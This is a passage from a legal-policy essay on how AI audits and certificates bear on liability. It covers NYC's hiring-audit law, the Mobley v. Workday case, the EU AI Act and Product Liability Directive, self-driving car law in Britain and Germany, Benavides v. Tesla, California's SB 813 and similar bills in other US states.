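Enforcement has been weak too. The New York State Comptroller audited how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The December 2025 report called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026)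 reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 possible cases. They made 13 recommendations, and DCI Consulting says the department agreed to adopt most of them.

*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day. But the absence of a fine doesn't show that an employer's audit was sound, because the department had hardly been checking. *Local Law No. 25* (New York City Council, 2026) ordered a study of how these tools affect employees, which may provide better evidence than a count of websites.

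### California's testing factors

California has no equivalent yearly audit in its employment rules, and instead tells courts how to weigh whatever testing an employer has done. Under the California Civil Rights Council's rules, in force since October 2025, an employer may not use an automated system that discriminates on any ground protected by the state's employment law, which includes age and disability. Evidence of anti-bias testing is relevant both to the claim and to any defence. So is the lack of such evidence. The rules direct attention to the quality, effectiveness, recency and scope of the testing, to its results, and to what the employer did about them. (A separate California law deals with AI audits in general.)

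These factors would expose most of the weaknesses of the combined audit in the table above. Suppose a rejected applicant aged 58 sues the small employer in California, and the employer offers its New York audit as a defense. The audit is independent, and its result for women looks good. But it didn't test for age bias, and it combines data on this employer's 200 applicants with data on 10,000 others. If the developer changed the software after the auditor collected the data, the audit is also out of date. A judge could reasonably give it almost no weight in this lawsuit, and somewhat more in one about sex discrimination at a larger employer whose applicants made up most of the data.

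The last factor, the employer's response, can make a bad result more useful to an employer than a good one. Suppose an employer's own test gives a ratio of 0.6 for women, and the employer discovers that the tool marks people down for gaps in their employment. It removes that criterion, tests again and gets 0.9. It now has evidence that it looked for a problem, found one and fixed it. The change also avoids what the Justice Department fears, because it applies to all applicants and doesn't adjust anyone's score by sex.

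An employer that finds a ratio of 0.6 and does nothing is in a worse position than before it tested, because it now knows about the disparity. Lawyers therefore often advise clients to test under legal privilege, which lets them keep the results from the other side in a lawsuit. The National Law Review suggests that this will become more valuable as federal guidance disappears. But in California, an employer that keeps all its results secret may look as though it never tested, and it generally can't show a court the favourable part of a privileged test and hide the rest. The rules at least remove the easiest protection, which is to avoid testing so that no bad result exists.

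Employers would find a fixed pass mark easier to follow than a list of factors. A company that tests carefully in California can't know in advance how much the testing will count. But the combined audit in the table would have met a pass mark based on the impact ratio, and employers could meet such a mark by choosing which data to combine.

Other states have also put the duty on the employer without making a certificate a defence. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment and required employers to give notice when they use it, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Mills reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim, so an employer there can't avoid liability by saying that the software made the decision.

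### Mobley v. Workday

The largest American lawsuit over hiring software concerns the supplier's share of the responsibility. In February 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man in his forties with a disability, sued Workday but none of the employers that used its software. He said that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

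Workday said it only supplied software. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, ruled that Workday was not an employment agency, because nothing suggested that it recruited candidates. But Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that Workday could be the employers' "agent", because they had plausibly delegated the traditional work of rejecting and advancing candidates to it. Lin gave the example of a supplier that secretly designs its software to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers wouldn't be liable for intentional discrimination because they didn't know about it, so if the supplier weren't liable either, nobody would be.

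In May 2025 Lin provisionally let people aged 40 and over join the age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the plaintiffs had to meet only a low standard, and that Lin saw a possible "unified policy" in the use of Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. More than 15,000 people have since joined. In January 2026 Workday argued that the federal age law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, a position that HR Dive says two federal appeals courts have taken, but Lin refused to dismiss the claim. In June, Lin let claims under California law proceed because Workday could be answerable for what happened at its headquarters there, according to People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026).

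The plaintiffs now want to bring their race, sex, age and disability claims on behalf of much larger groups. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to refuse their request and to break up the age group. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. No court has decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes Workday's arguments. The company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says two different companies built the three features in dispute and trained them on different data. It also says each of its more than 11,500 customers decides whether to switch a feature on and how to set it up, and each customer's recruiters decide whom to reject. Workday concludes that a court could judge only job by job whether it acted as an agent.

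This defence should worry Workday's customers, because if the results depend on how each employer sets up the software and for which job, an employer can't rely on an audit of other companies' data. Albemarle couldn't extend its tests to other jobs for much the same reason. If the plaintiffs are right that the software applies one policy everywhere, every customer could learn a great deal from a single good audit, but a bad one would implicate them all. An employer that wants to cite a supplier's audit should therefore ask the supplier to confirm in writing that the audit applies to the employer's settings and jobs.

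Workday also says that applicants described the same outcome, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at the nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features did no harm, because most applicants for any job are rejected or hear nothing. If a tool cut older applicants' chance of an interview from 4% to 2%, it would halve their prospects, but the share rejected or ignored would rise only from 96% to 98%. Workday's argument is stronger against applicants whom no disputed feature ever scored, since they have no complaint about the software.

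A ruling that Workday is an "agent" would let applicants sue it as well as the employer. An employer normally remains liable for what its agent does on its behalf, and it can't avoid discrimination law by handing the screening to someone else, just as the owner of the *Muncaster Castle* couldn't avoid its duty by hiring good repairers. The two companies could then divide the cost by contract, sensibly according to what each can control. Workday can compare how a feature performs across thousands of employers and warn them when it does badly. Only the employer knows what the job requires. It also chooses the settings and can tell its recruiters to read the applications that the software ranks low.

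Testing for age bias requires knowing applicants' ages. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data obtained in the lawsuit didn't include it. Employers often avoid asking for a date of birth so that nobody can accuse them of using it. An employer could instead invite applicants to give their age range on a separate form that recruiters never see, as many employers already do for race and sex. It could then calculate the impact ratio for people over 40, as New York's auditors do for women.

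## European AI law and automated driving: protection tied to the intended use

Workday says that each customer decides how to set up the software and which jobs to use it for. European customers have less freedom because the EU's AI Act requires the developer to state what a system is for, and many of a deployer's legal duties depend on that statement. British and German law set similar limits for people in self-driving cars, but excuse them for much of what happens within those limits. The AI Act does not give deployers comparable protection for staying within the stated use.

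The Act's main duties concern *high-risk* AI. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education or policing. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do.

### The deployer's duties

Suppose a staffing agency in Antwerp buys software that ranks job applicants, and the developer's instructions limit it to call-centre jobs. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the agency's staff must follow those instructions, and someone with the training and authority to intervene must oversee the software. If the agency controls the input data, that data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative in view of the intended purpose". CVs from call-centre applicants would meet this requirement if they resembled those of the people who actually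 apply, but nurses' CVs would not, even if they were complete. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a deployer to check for distribution shift.

The Act also requires the agency to monitor the software. If the agency has reason to think that the software may endanger people's health, safety or basic rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the developer and the authorities and stop using it. It must report a serious incident immediately. An agency that noticed its software rejecting nearly everyone over 50 could not rely on the developer's declaration of compliance to keep using it.

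Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. These logs can show which version was running on a given day, but someone who sues a year after an injury may find that the deployer has lawfully deleted them.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

The Act calls the developer a "provider", and a deployer can become one too. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens if the deployer puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The agency's position depends on what it does:

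| What the agency does | Its likely position |
|---|---|
| Ranks call-centre applicants with the call-centre software | Deployer |
| Retrains that software to rank nurses | Provider, because it has substantially modified a high-risk system |
| Sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank nurses | Provider, because it has given an ordinary system a high-risk purpose |
| Ranks nurses with the call-centre software, unmodified | Probably still a deployer, in breach of its duty to follow instructions |

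The last case is the hardest to classify. The rule about changing a system's purpose covers only systems that were not high-risk before, and hiring software already counted as high-risk. The rule about modification seems to require a change to the software itself. The Act also defines a system's intended purpose as the use the developer specifies, so the agency can't change it just by ignoring it. The result is odd, because the agency must take on a provider's duties if it repurposes a chatbot but not if it misuses a specialised tool, though the nurses run much the same risk either way.

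CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, adds that the intended purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems can be hard to identify. Deployers may not know when they have used such a system outside that purpose.

A new provider has to assess the system, write the technical documents and declare that it complies. It can't rely on the original developer's declaration, which covered something else. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 to spell out how the original developer must help the new provider. The developer must hand over documents, disclose known limitations and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can do that in one sentence of its terms, so an employer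 should look for that sentence before building a hiring tool on the chatbot.

### Who checks, and what the authorities presume

If the agency asks for the certificate behind its hiring software, it will usually get the developer's own declaration, because developers normally assess their own systems in the areas listed in Annex III. Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, need an outside assessor unless the developer has fully applied the relevant *harmonised standards*, which are European technical standards that the EU has officially listed. The European Commission can extend outside assessment to the other areas without a new law, after considering how well self-assessment has worked.

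A developer that follows a harmonised standard gains a rebuttable presumption that its system complies with the EU AI Act. Article 40, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, limits this presumption to the requirements that the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that public authorities then have to disprove conformity. This helps developers in disputes with regulators, but people injured by the system are not parties to those disputes, and deployers are usually not parties either.

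By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the standards that could support a presumption of conformity. They had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the published standard covers the developer's quality management, so the agency would learn little from it about how well the software ranks applicants.

Under the European Commission's *Article 42*, authorities also presume that a system meets one of the Act's data requirements if the developer trained and tested it on data reflecting the "geographical, behavioural, contextual or functional setting" of its intended use. The presumption adds little in practice, because the requirement itself is that the data suit that setting. But it makes the match between test and use a legal condition, which few certificates do.

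However, the match is with the developer's intended use, not the deployer's actual use. If the developer tested its software on Belgian call-centre applicants, it keeps the presumption even while the agency uses the software to rank nurses. The agency can't treat the presumption as evidence about nurses, because nobody has tested the software on them.

### The dates after the Omnibus

The duties in Article 26 don't bind the agency yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the standards and many national authorities weren't ready. The Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

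Older systems get a larger concession. If a developer has sold at least one copy of a system before the relevant date, the high-risk rules don't apply to any copy of it until its design changes significantly. If the developer first sells its hiring software in November 2027 and the agency buys an unchanged copy in 2029, neither company has the Act's high-risk duties for that software. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. This gives developers time to adapt, but it also rewards them for leaving old designs unchanged, and a buyer in 2029 may wrongly assume that anything on the market has passed the new assessment.

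### Claims for damages

If the agency follows every instruction but the software still discriminates, the AI Act gives the agency no defence when a rejected applicant sues. Article 26 leaves a deployer's other duties under EU and national law in place, so the applicant can still rely on discrimination law. Where national law requires proof of carelessness, a court can treat the agency's compliance with the instructions as evidence of care, and a breach of them as evidence of carelessness.

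If following the instructions and relying on the declaration of conformity gave a deployer a complete defence, the deployer and developer could decide between themselves how much an injured third party may claim, because the developer writes the instructions and usually signs the declaration. Deployers could still fairly complain that the AI Act gives them duties without protection. A company that has trained its staff, checked its data and kept its logs has done more than most, and some reward would encourage others to do the same.

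The European Commission's draft AI Liability Directive would have gone further against careless deployers. If a deployer had ignored the instructions or fed in data unsuited to the intended purpose, a court could have presumed that this caused the harmful output, unless the deployer proved otherwise. The Commission formally withdrew the draft in October 2025, and EU law still has no general liability regime for AI (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026, *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*). Some politicians want to try again. Jahangir (2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*) interviewed Brando Benifei, one of the AI Act's negotiators, about the gaps that the withdrawal left. But the centrist parties in the European Parliament disagree about new liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

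The EU has passed a new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products that injure people or damage their property, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. Consumers will also be able to claim for lost data (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Some countries will miss the deadline. Five days before it, Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

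The directive matters to deployers because they can count as manufacturers under it. According to the European Parliament's summary, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. A modification is substantial if product safety law treats it as such. Where that law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes or increases the danger.

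For example, a warehouse operator might retrain the vision software on its robots to recognise a new kind of pallet. A robot then fails to detect a visitor and breaks her leg. If the retraining was a substantial modification, she has to prove only that the modified robot was defective and injured her. The operator can't cite the robot's original certificate for software it has since changed. It can avoid liability by proving that the defect lay in a part it had not modified, such as the brakes.

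The warehouse might also argue that it never "put into service" anything, because the robots were already on the market when it retrained them. Accepting that argument would defeat much of the rule's purpose, since a substantially modified product is supposed to count as a new one. But courts have not yet decided how the rule applies to a company that modifies a product only for its own use.

If the warehouse had not changed the software but had run the robots in a darker building than the instructions allowed, it would not be a manufacturer. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) allows other claims under national law, in contract or for fault, so the visitor could still sue for negligence, with the instructions as her best evidence. The warehouse would have taken the same kind of risk as a hospital that uses a device outside its clearance. Whether or not the warehouse changed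 the software, the directive does not protect it on the ground that somebody had certified the robot.

### Who answers when a car drives itself

The AI Act leaves cars almost entirely to vehicle law, where lawmakers have considered more carefully what protection users get in return for keeping to the intended use.

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a car to drive itself in stated locations and circumstances, for example on motorways. While an authorised feature is on, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" and is not criminally liable for how the car drives. If the car speeds, the company responsible for the feature must answer to the regulator. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

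The immunity ends if the car tells the user to take over (a "transition demand") and the time allowed for doing so runs out. It does not cover illegal parking or unpaid tolls, and the user also remains responsible for duties unrelated to how the car drives, such as insuring it.

The immunity also covers only criminal offences. When an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, a 2018 Act makes the insurer pay the people injured, and the insurer can then claim from whoever was at fault. The British immunity therefore leaves victims with someone to sue, unlike the American immunity for buyers of designated anti-terrorism technology.

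A user who departs from the authorised conditions of use may lose a claim for their own injuries, but third parties keep theirs. The insurer owes the user nothing if the accident was wholly due to the user's negligence in letting the car start driving itself when that was not appropriate. The policy may also exclude an owner's injuries if they result from forbidden software changes, or from failing to install an update that the owner should have known was critical to safety.

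German law expects more of the driver than British law does. The Road Traffic Act permits automated driving only when the driver uses the function as intended. The driver may look away from the road but must stay alert enough to take over. They must take over without delay when the car asks, or when they realise, or should realise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for intended use have ended. Suppose a car is built to drive itself in motorway traffic jams, and heavy snow begins to fall while the driver is answering email. If the car raises no alarm, a British user would generally keep the immunity. But a German driver who heard other cars sounding their horns, looked up at a white road and went back to the email would be at fault.

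The German rule guards against a car that fails to detect when it is leaving its authorised conditions, but it relies on a person whom the law has just allowed to stop watching. The British rule relies on the car to detect this. That gives developers a strong reason to build cars that can do so, much as BoneXpert rejects unusual X-rays, but if the detection fails there may be no second check.

Germany also makes sure that somebody pays for injuries by holding the car's keeper, usually its owner, liable even if nobody was careless. The driver is presumed to be at fault and is liable too unless they prove otherwise. The cap on compensation for death and injury doubles to €10 million if an automated function caused the accident. The car must record when control passes between driver and system and when the system prompts the driver to take over, which should prevent many arguments about who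 was driving.

### The American rule on federal standards

American carmakers certify for themselves that each model meets the federal safety standards, and they do not need a regulator's approval before selling it. Under the statute behind those standards, compliance "does not exempt a person from liability at common law", so a jury can find that a car met every standard and was still defective.

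A safety standard can block a lawsuit that would frustrate the regulators' aims, but meeting the standard isn't enough by itself. In 2000 the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that a 1987 Honda should have had a driver's airbag, because regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint, and a ruling for the injured driver would have removed that choice. In 2011 the Court allowed a claim about a lap-only seat belt, although the standard permitted such belts, because preserving the choice was not an important aim of the regulators in that case.

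### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known American verdict on driver assistance concerns a crash on a road for which nobody had approved the system. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and adjusts the car's speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h), according to Insurance Journal (2026). It hit an SUV parked on the shoulder, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

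The road McGee was driving on ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. According to Tesla's manual, the steering function was for fully attentive drivers on limited-access highways, which have no such junctions. The car let McGee switch it on anyway. He also had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. He testified that he had expected the car to brake if something was in the way.

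No certifier had approved Autopilot for that road, and no federal standard governed where drivers could use it. The only statement of its intended use came from the developer and excluded the road. McGee could therefore rely only on his impression of what the car could do. Even if a certifier had tested Autopilot on motorways and found it excellent, that finding would not have covered a junction with a stop sign.

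In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami blamed both McGee and Tesla. Parameter gives Tesla's share of the fault as 33%, and its share of the compensation as $19.5 million for Benavides's death and $23.1 million for Angulo's injuries. The total compensation must then have been about $129 million:

| | Share of fault | Share of compensation | Punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGee | 67% | about $86 million | none |
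| Tesla | 33% | $42.6 million | $200 million |

The court did not order McGee to pay the $86 million, because he had already settled with the plaintiffs, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. If he settled for less, as seems likely for a private driver, the plaintiffs will never receive the difference. Under the new EU directive, a third party's fault does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to an injured person, so on the same findings a carmaker would owe the full $129 million and could then try to recover part of it from the driver. It would not owe punitive damages under the directive.

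Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million. It asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, arguing that the verdict "flies in the face of basic Florida tort law" (Electrek, 2026). In February 2026 Bloom refused, finding that the evidence more than supported the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla's appeal is pending before the federal appeals court for Florida.

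Tesla's case has some merit. McGee was looking for his phone when he should have been watching the road, which he could easily have done. He was also pressing the accelerator, and the manual said not to use the steering function there. The jury accepted much of this when it gave him two-thirds of the blame.

But a manual is a poor way to keep drivers within a limit, because many of them will never read about it. In 2017, after an earlier fatal crash in Florida, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that carmakers use the car's own data to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla was therefore warned two years before McGee's crash. Unlike any driver, it could also have written the limit into the software once for every car, so that the system would not switch on outside the roads for which Tesla had designed it.

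The appeal may decide how far American law requires that. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, filed a brief urging the court to throw out the verdict and reject a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features" (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026). Its concern is reasonable, since a jury can always imagine one more safety feature after an accident. But if a developer could satisfy its whole duty by printing the intended use in the manual, it could sell a system that works almost anywhere and leave its customers responsible for what happens in most of the places they use it.

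## California's move from a full defence to relevant evidence

No outside body had approved Autopilot for the road where McGee crashed, so the Miami jury never had to decide how much a certificate should count. California state senator Jerry McNerney tried to settle that question by statute. His Senate Bill 813, as introduced in March 2025, gave almost complete protection to anyone who built or used a certified AI system. By the time Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026, it treated an audit only as a piece of evidence.

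### The first version

Under the March 2025 version of SB 813, the state's attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, the defendant would have an affirmative defence as long as the certificate was in force at the time of the injury. The only exception was for claims of intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for an April hearing, notes that the defence covered developers, deployers and end users, even if they had been negligent.

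The analysis gives the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. One car kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family can recover nothing from the company or the software's developer, and the only penalty is that the certifier loses its designation.

The defence also depended little on the conditions in which a system had been tested. Our hospital would have had to prove that its nodule detector held a certificate on the day of the scan, but not that anybody had tested it on children. The parents' only remaining argument would have been that a certificate for adults did not make the detector "certified" for a child, because the bill required each certifier to plan how it would set the "scope and duration" of its certificates. But the defence itself did not mention scope.

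In its analysis, the committee objected mainly that deployers were "incentivized not to examine the potential dangers" of a certified system, since only intentional misconduct defeated the defence. A company that looked for faults and found some might seem to have caused the harm knowingly, and it could avoid that risk by never looking. The committee also expected certifiers to compete for clients by lowering their standards. The attorney general had to designate at least one certifier and could not change the certifier's plan, and each certifier would audit its own independence.

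The bill's sponsor, a nonprofit called Fathom, told the committee that probably only a handful of organisations had the expertise to become certifiers, and that it was one of them. A certificate that brings immunity is worth more to the body that sells it, which is a reason to check Fathom's arguments carefully, though it doesn't make them wrong.

Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman told Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) that companies would meet a heightened standard of care in an area such as children's safety in exchange for protection from some legal risk. He conceded that some risk would remain, but said it would be lower than under the industry standard. A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill because they thought AI was changing too fast for ordinary regulators. In *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, the Reason Foundation welcomed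 the prospect of clear rules in place of lawsuits, but warned that private certifiers might gradually acquire the powers of a regulator.

Even if Freedman was right about the risk, the defence could have left more injured people without compensation. Suppose uncertified systems injure 100 people a year, half of whom win compensation. Certification prevents 40 of the injuries, and the defence blocks every claim for the other 60. Fewer people are hurt, but the number without compensation rises from 50 to 60. In this example, certification would have to prevent more than half of all injuries to reduce that number.

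The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, said the exchange was unnecessary. They argued that a company that met a certifier's meaningful standards could already tell a court so, and that injured people should not lose their claims because a certifier's standards were poor. The law Newsom signed comes close to this position.

### How the protection disappeared

At the April 2025 hearing, McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken due care. Deployers lost their protection altogether. The presumption was also weak, because a claimant could overcome it with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it, so one credible expert might have been enough.

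The bill did not pass the legislature that year. McNerney brought it back in January 2026. The new version would have a state commission designate the certifiers, now called "independent verification organizations", and would protect no one. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), the trade association TechNet complained that it "lacks clear incentives". The Senate passed the bill by 31 votes to 7.

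The sentence about evidence first appeared in July, among the amendments listed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). At that stage the commission was to write two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and one for systems that went well beyond it. The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that legislators later dropped both the commission and its standards. They gave a smaller task to the existing Government Operations Agency, which must set criteria by January 2028 for designating certifiers.

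| Version | Legal effect of a certificate or audit | Our hospital, which used adult-tested software on a child |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Affirmative defence for any defendant | Probably wins |
| After the April 2025 hearing | Weak presumption of care, for developers only | No protection |
| January 2026 | None stated | No protection |
| Signed September 2026 | Relevant evidence for or against any defendant | Can cite the audit, but the jury may give it little weight |

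### What a court can do with the final clause

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the law as signed. Section 8898.4 applies to lawsuits alleging that a defendant's "development, modification, or use" of an AI system caused harm. In these lawsuits, the fact that someone performed an audit according to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

The clause covers use, so a deployer can rely on it. If the parents of the twelve-year-old sued in California, their lawyers could not keep a qualifying audit from the jury by arguing that it was irrelevant. But the judge could not dismiss the case because of the audit, and the parents could win even if the audit was flawless. This is close to the ordinary American rule that compliance with a standard is evidence of care, so the clause probably changes few outcomes.

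The difference between the audited use and the actual use then affects how much weight the audit gets. The clause gives no guidance on this, but a judge could borrow the factors in California's employment rules, which include the scope of the testing. An audit that covered only adults would be weak on scope. The parents could also use the audit, because the clause makes it relevant to the whole action, not just the defence. A report limited to adults would be good evidence that the hospital had received a warning sign, if someone there had read the report or should have.

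Section 8898.4 refers only to "an audit", so it is unclear which audits the clause covers. The law defines a "covered AI audit" as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. An earlier draft had defined it as an audit of whether the AI system itself met minimum safety and reliability requirements. A court could limit the clause to covered AI audits, and so to audits of internal controls, or read "an audit" literally and also apply the clause to a performance test, which would usually be more informative to a jury.

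It is also unclear what counts as a "standard identified under this chapter" now that the state no longer has to write any. The agency must identify and consider existing standards when it sets its criteria for certifiers. If it identifies ISO/IEC 42001, a defendant could argue that an audit against that standard qualifies. Until the agency identifies some standards, probably no audit can qualify.

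An audit of the developer's internal controls examines procedures, so our hospital would learn little from it about how well the software detects nodules. An audit of the hospital's own controls would be much more relevant, because the mistake was partly procedural. Nobody had turned the software off for patients outside the label. The final wording seems to allow such an audit, since legislators deleted a requirement that the auditor have examined "the system or model". Such an audit could help a hospital that had a working check on patients' ages and suffered a rare failure, but it would hurt one whose auditor had pointed out that there was no check.

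The law does not require an audit, and nobody is liable solely for failing to meet one of its standards. A claimant could still mention the lack of an audit alongside other evidence of carelessness.

### The auditor registry

A companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, will require anyone who sells or conducts covered AI audits in California to join a public register first, starting in January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 takes effect in January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. For the two years in between, an audit may count in court even though the auditor didn't have to register.

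The most useful rule for deployers requires a registered auditor to report the audit's scope, results and limitations, including anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in access or evidence. NCS4's public report on Evolv's weapon scanner would have been more useful to schools under such a rule. But an auditor hired to examine a system's use on adults does not have to list children as a gap, because they are outside the scope. A deployer therefore has to read the scope as well as the limitations.

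The deployer also has to obtain the report. The auditor must give it to the company it audited, which will often be the developer, but the law doesn't require either of them to publish it or pass it on. A hospital that buys audited software should ask for the full report before signing the contract. The auditor must keep its records for at least ten years, so the parents' lawyers may be able to obtain them even if the hospital never asked for the report.

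The independence rules are stricter than those for many existing certificates. Auditors may not evaluate their own work or negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. (An earlier draft would have barred them from taking such a job for a year afterwards.) SB 813 adds that a designated certifier's fee may not depend on the result. But the audited company still chooses and pays the auditor, as plants did in Gujarat, so an honest auditor can still lose the client. Neither law requires random assignment or independent repeat tests.

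### Other states

The Ohio bill most like California's first version would protect defendants much more than the law California ended up with. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would create a rebuttable presumption against liability for injury and property damage. It does not limit the presumption to developers, so a deployer could use it too. The bill was still in a House committee in spring 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628*.

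Ohio's text defines scope more carefully than McNerney's first version did. The injury must come from a risk that the certifier was licensed to cover and for which it verified the system. If the licence is limited to one part of the market, the system must belong to that part. A cybersecurity certificate would therefore not protect a hospital whose software missed a nodule.

The presumption would be hard to overcome once it applied. The claimant would have to show, by "clear and convincing evidence", that the defendant did something on a specified list and that this was a proximate cause of the injury. The list includes reckless misconduct, misleading the certifier, breaking an express condition of the verification and failing to report newly identified risks that the certifier requires companies to disclose, but not ordinary carelessness. A 60% likelihood that the defendant had done something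 on the list would be enough for a jury under the usual civil standard, but almost certainly not under this one.

The result for our hospital would depend on how the certifier worded its finding. If the verification expressly required the hospital to use the software only on adults, the parents could argue that the hospital had broken a condition. If the certifier had tested only adults but set no such condition, the hospital would probably keep the presumption. Certifiers would then have great influence over injured people's rights through the conditions they chose to set. Companies seeking certificates would have a reason to prefer certifiers that set few.

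Virginia also considered a licensing scheme. The version in the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 797* (2026) would have given immunity to the state, its officials and its advisory council, including for injuries from systems that a licensed certifier had verified, but not to developers or deployers. Legislators then reduced the bill to a study, with a report due by 1 November 2026, according to Williams Mullen's *General Assembly Hot Topic Bills* (2026). Fathom (2026) welcomed the reduced bill and reported votes of 84–14 and 40–0.

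Texas chose a defence that does not depend on an outside certifier. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans a short list of uses, such as deliberate unlawful discrimination. Developers and deployers have a defence if they discover their own violation in certain ways, including through testing, or through an internal review if they substantially follow a recognised framework for managing AI risks, such as the one from NIST, the US standards institute. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and the defence applies only to claims under the Act, so the defence would not stop an injured person from suing for negligence.

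Colorado has moved away from judging deployers by their procedures. Its 2024 AI Act would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and courts would have presumed that a company took such care if it followed the Act's procedures. The state repealed the Act in May 2026, before it took effect. The replacement removes the duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and the required impact assessments and risk management framework (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). It focuses on transparency and consumer rights when automated tools materially influence important decisions. It applies from January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on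 Transparency*, 2026).

Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act* (2026) reports that liability under the new Colorado law depends on the intended use, and that only the attorney general can enforce the law. Holland & Knight (2026) adds that a contract can't make one party pay for another's own discriminatory acts in using these tools, so a deployer can't rely on a developer's promise to cover claims over the deployer's own acts. A certificate doesn't appear to give the deployer or the developer a defence.

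| State | Legal effect | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| California, law | An audit is relevant evidence | Whichever side the audit supports |
| Ohio, bill | Presumption against liability for the verified risk | Developers and deployers |
| Virginia, law | A study only | Nobody yet |
| Texas, law | Defence for finding one's own violation, against the attorney general only | Developers and deployers |
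| Colorado, law | Apparently none for a certificate | Neither |

### Does protection lead to more checking or less?

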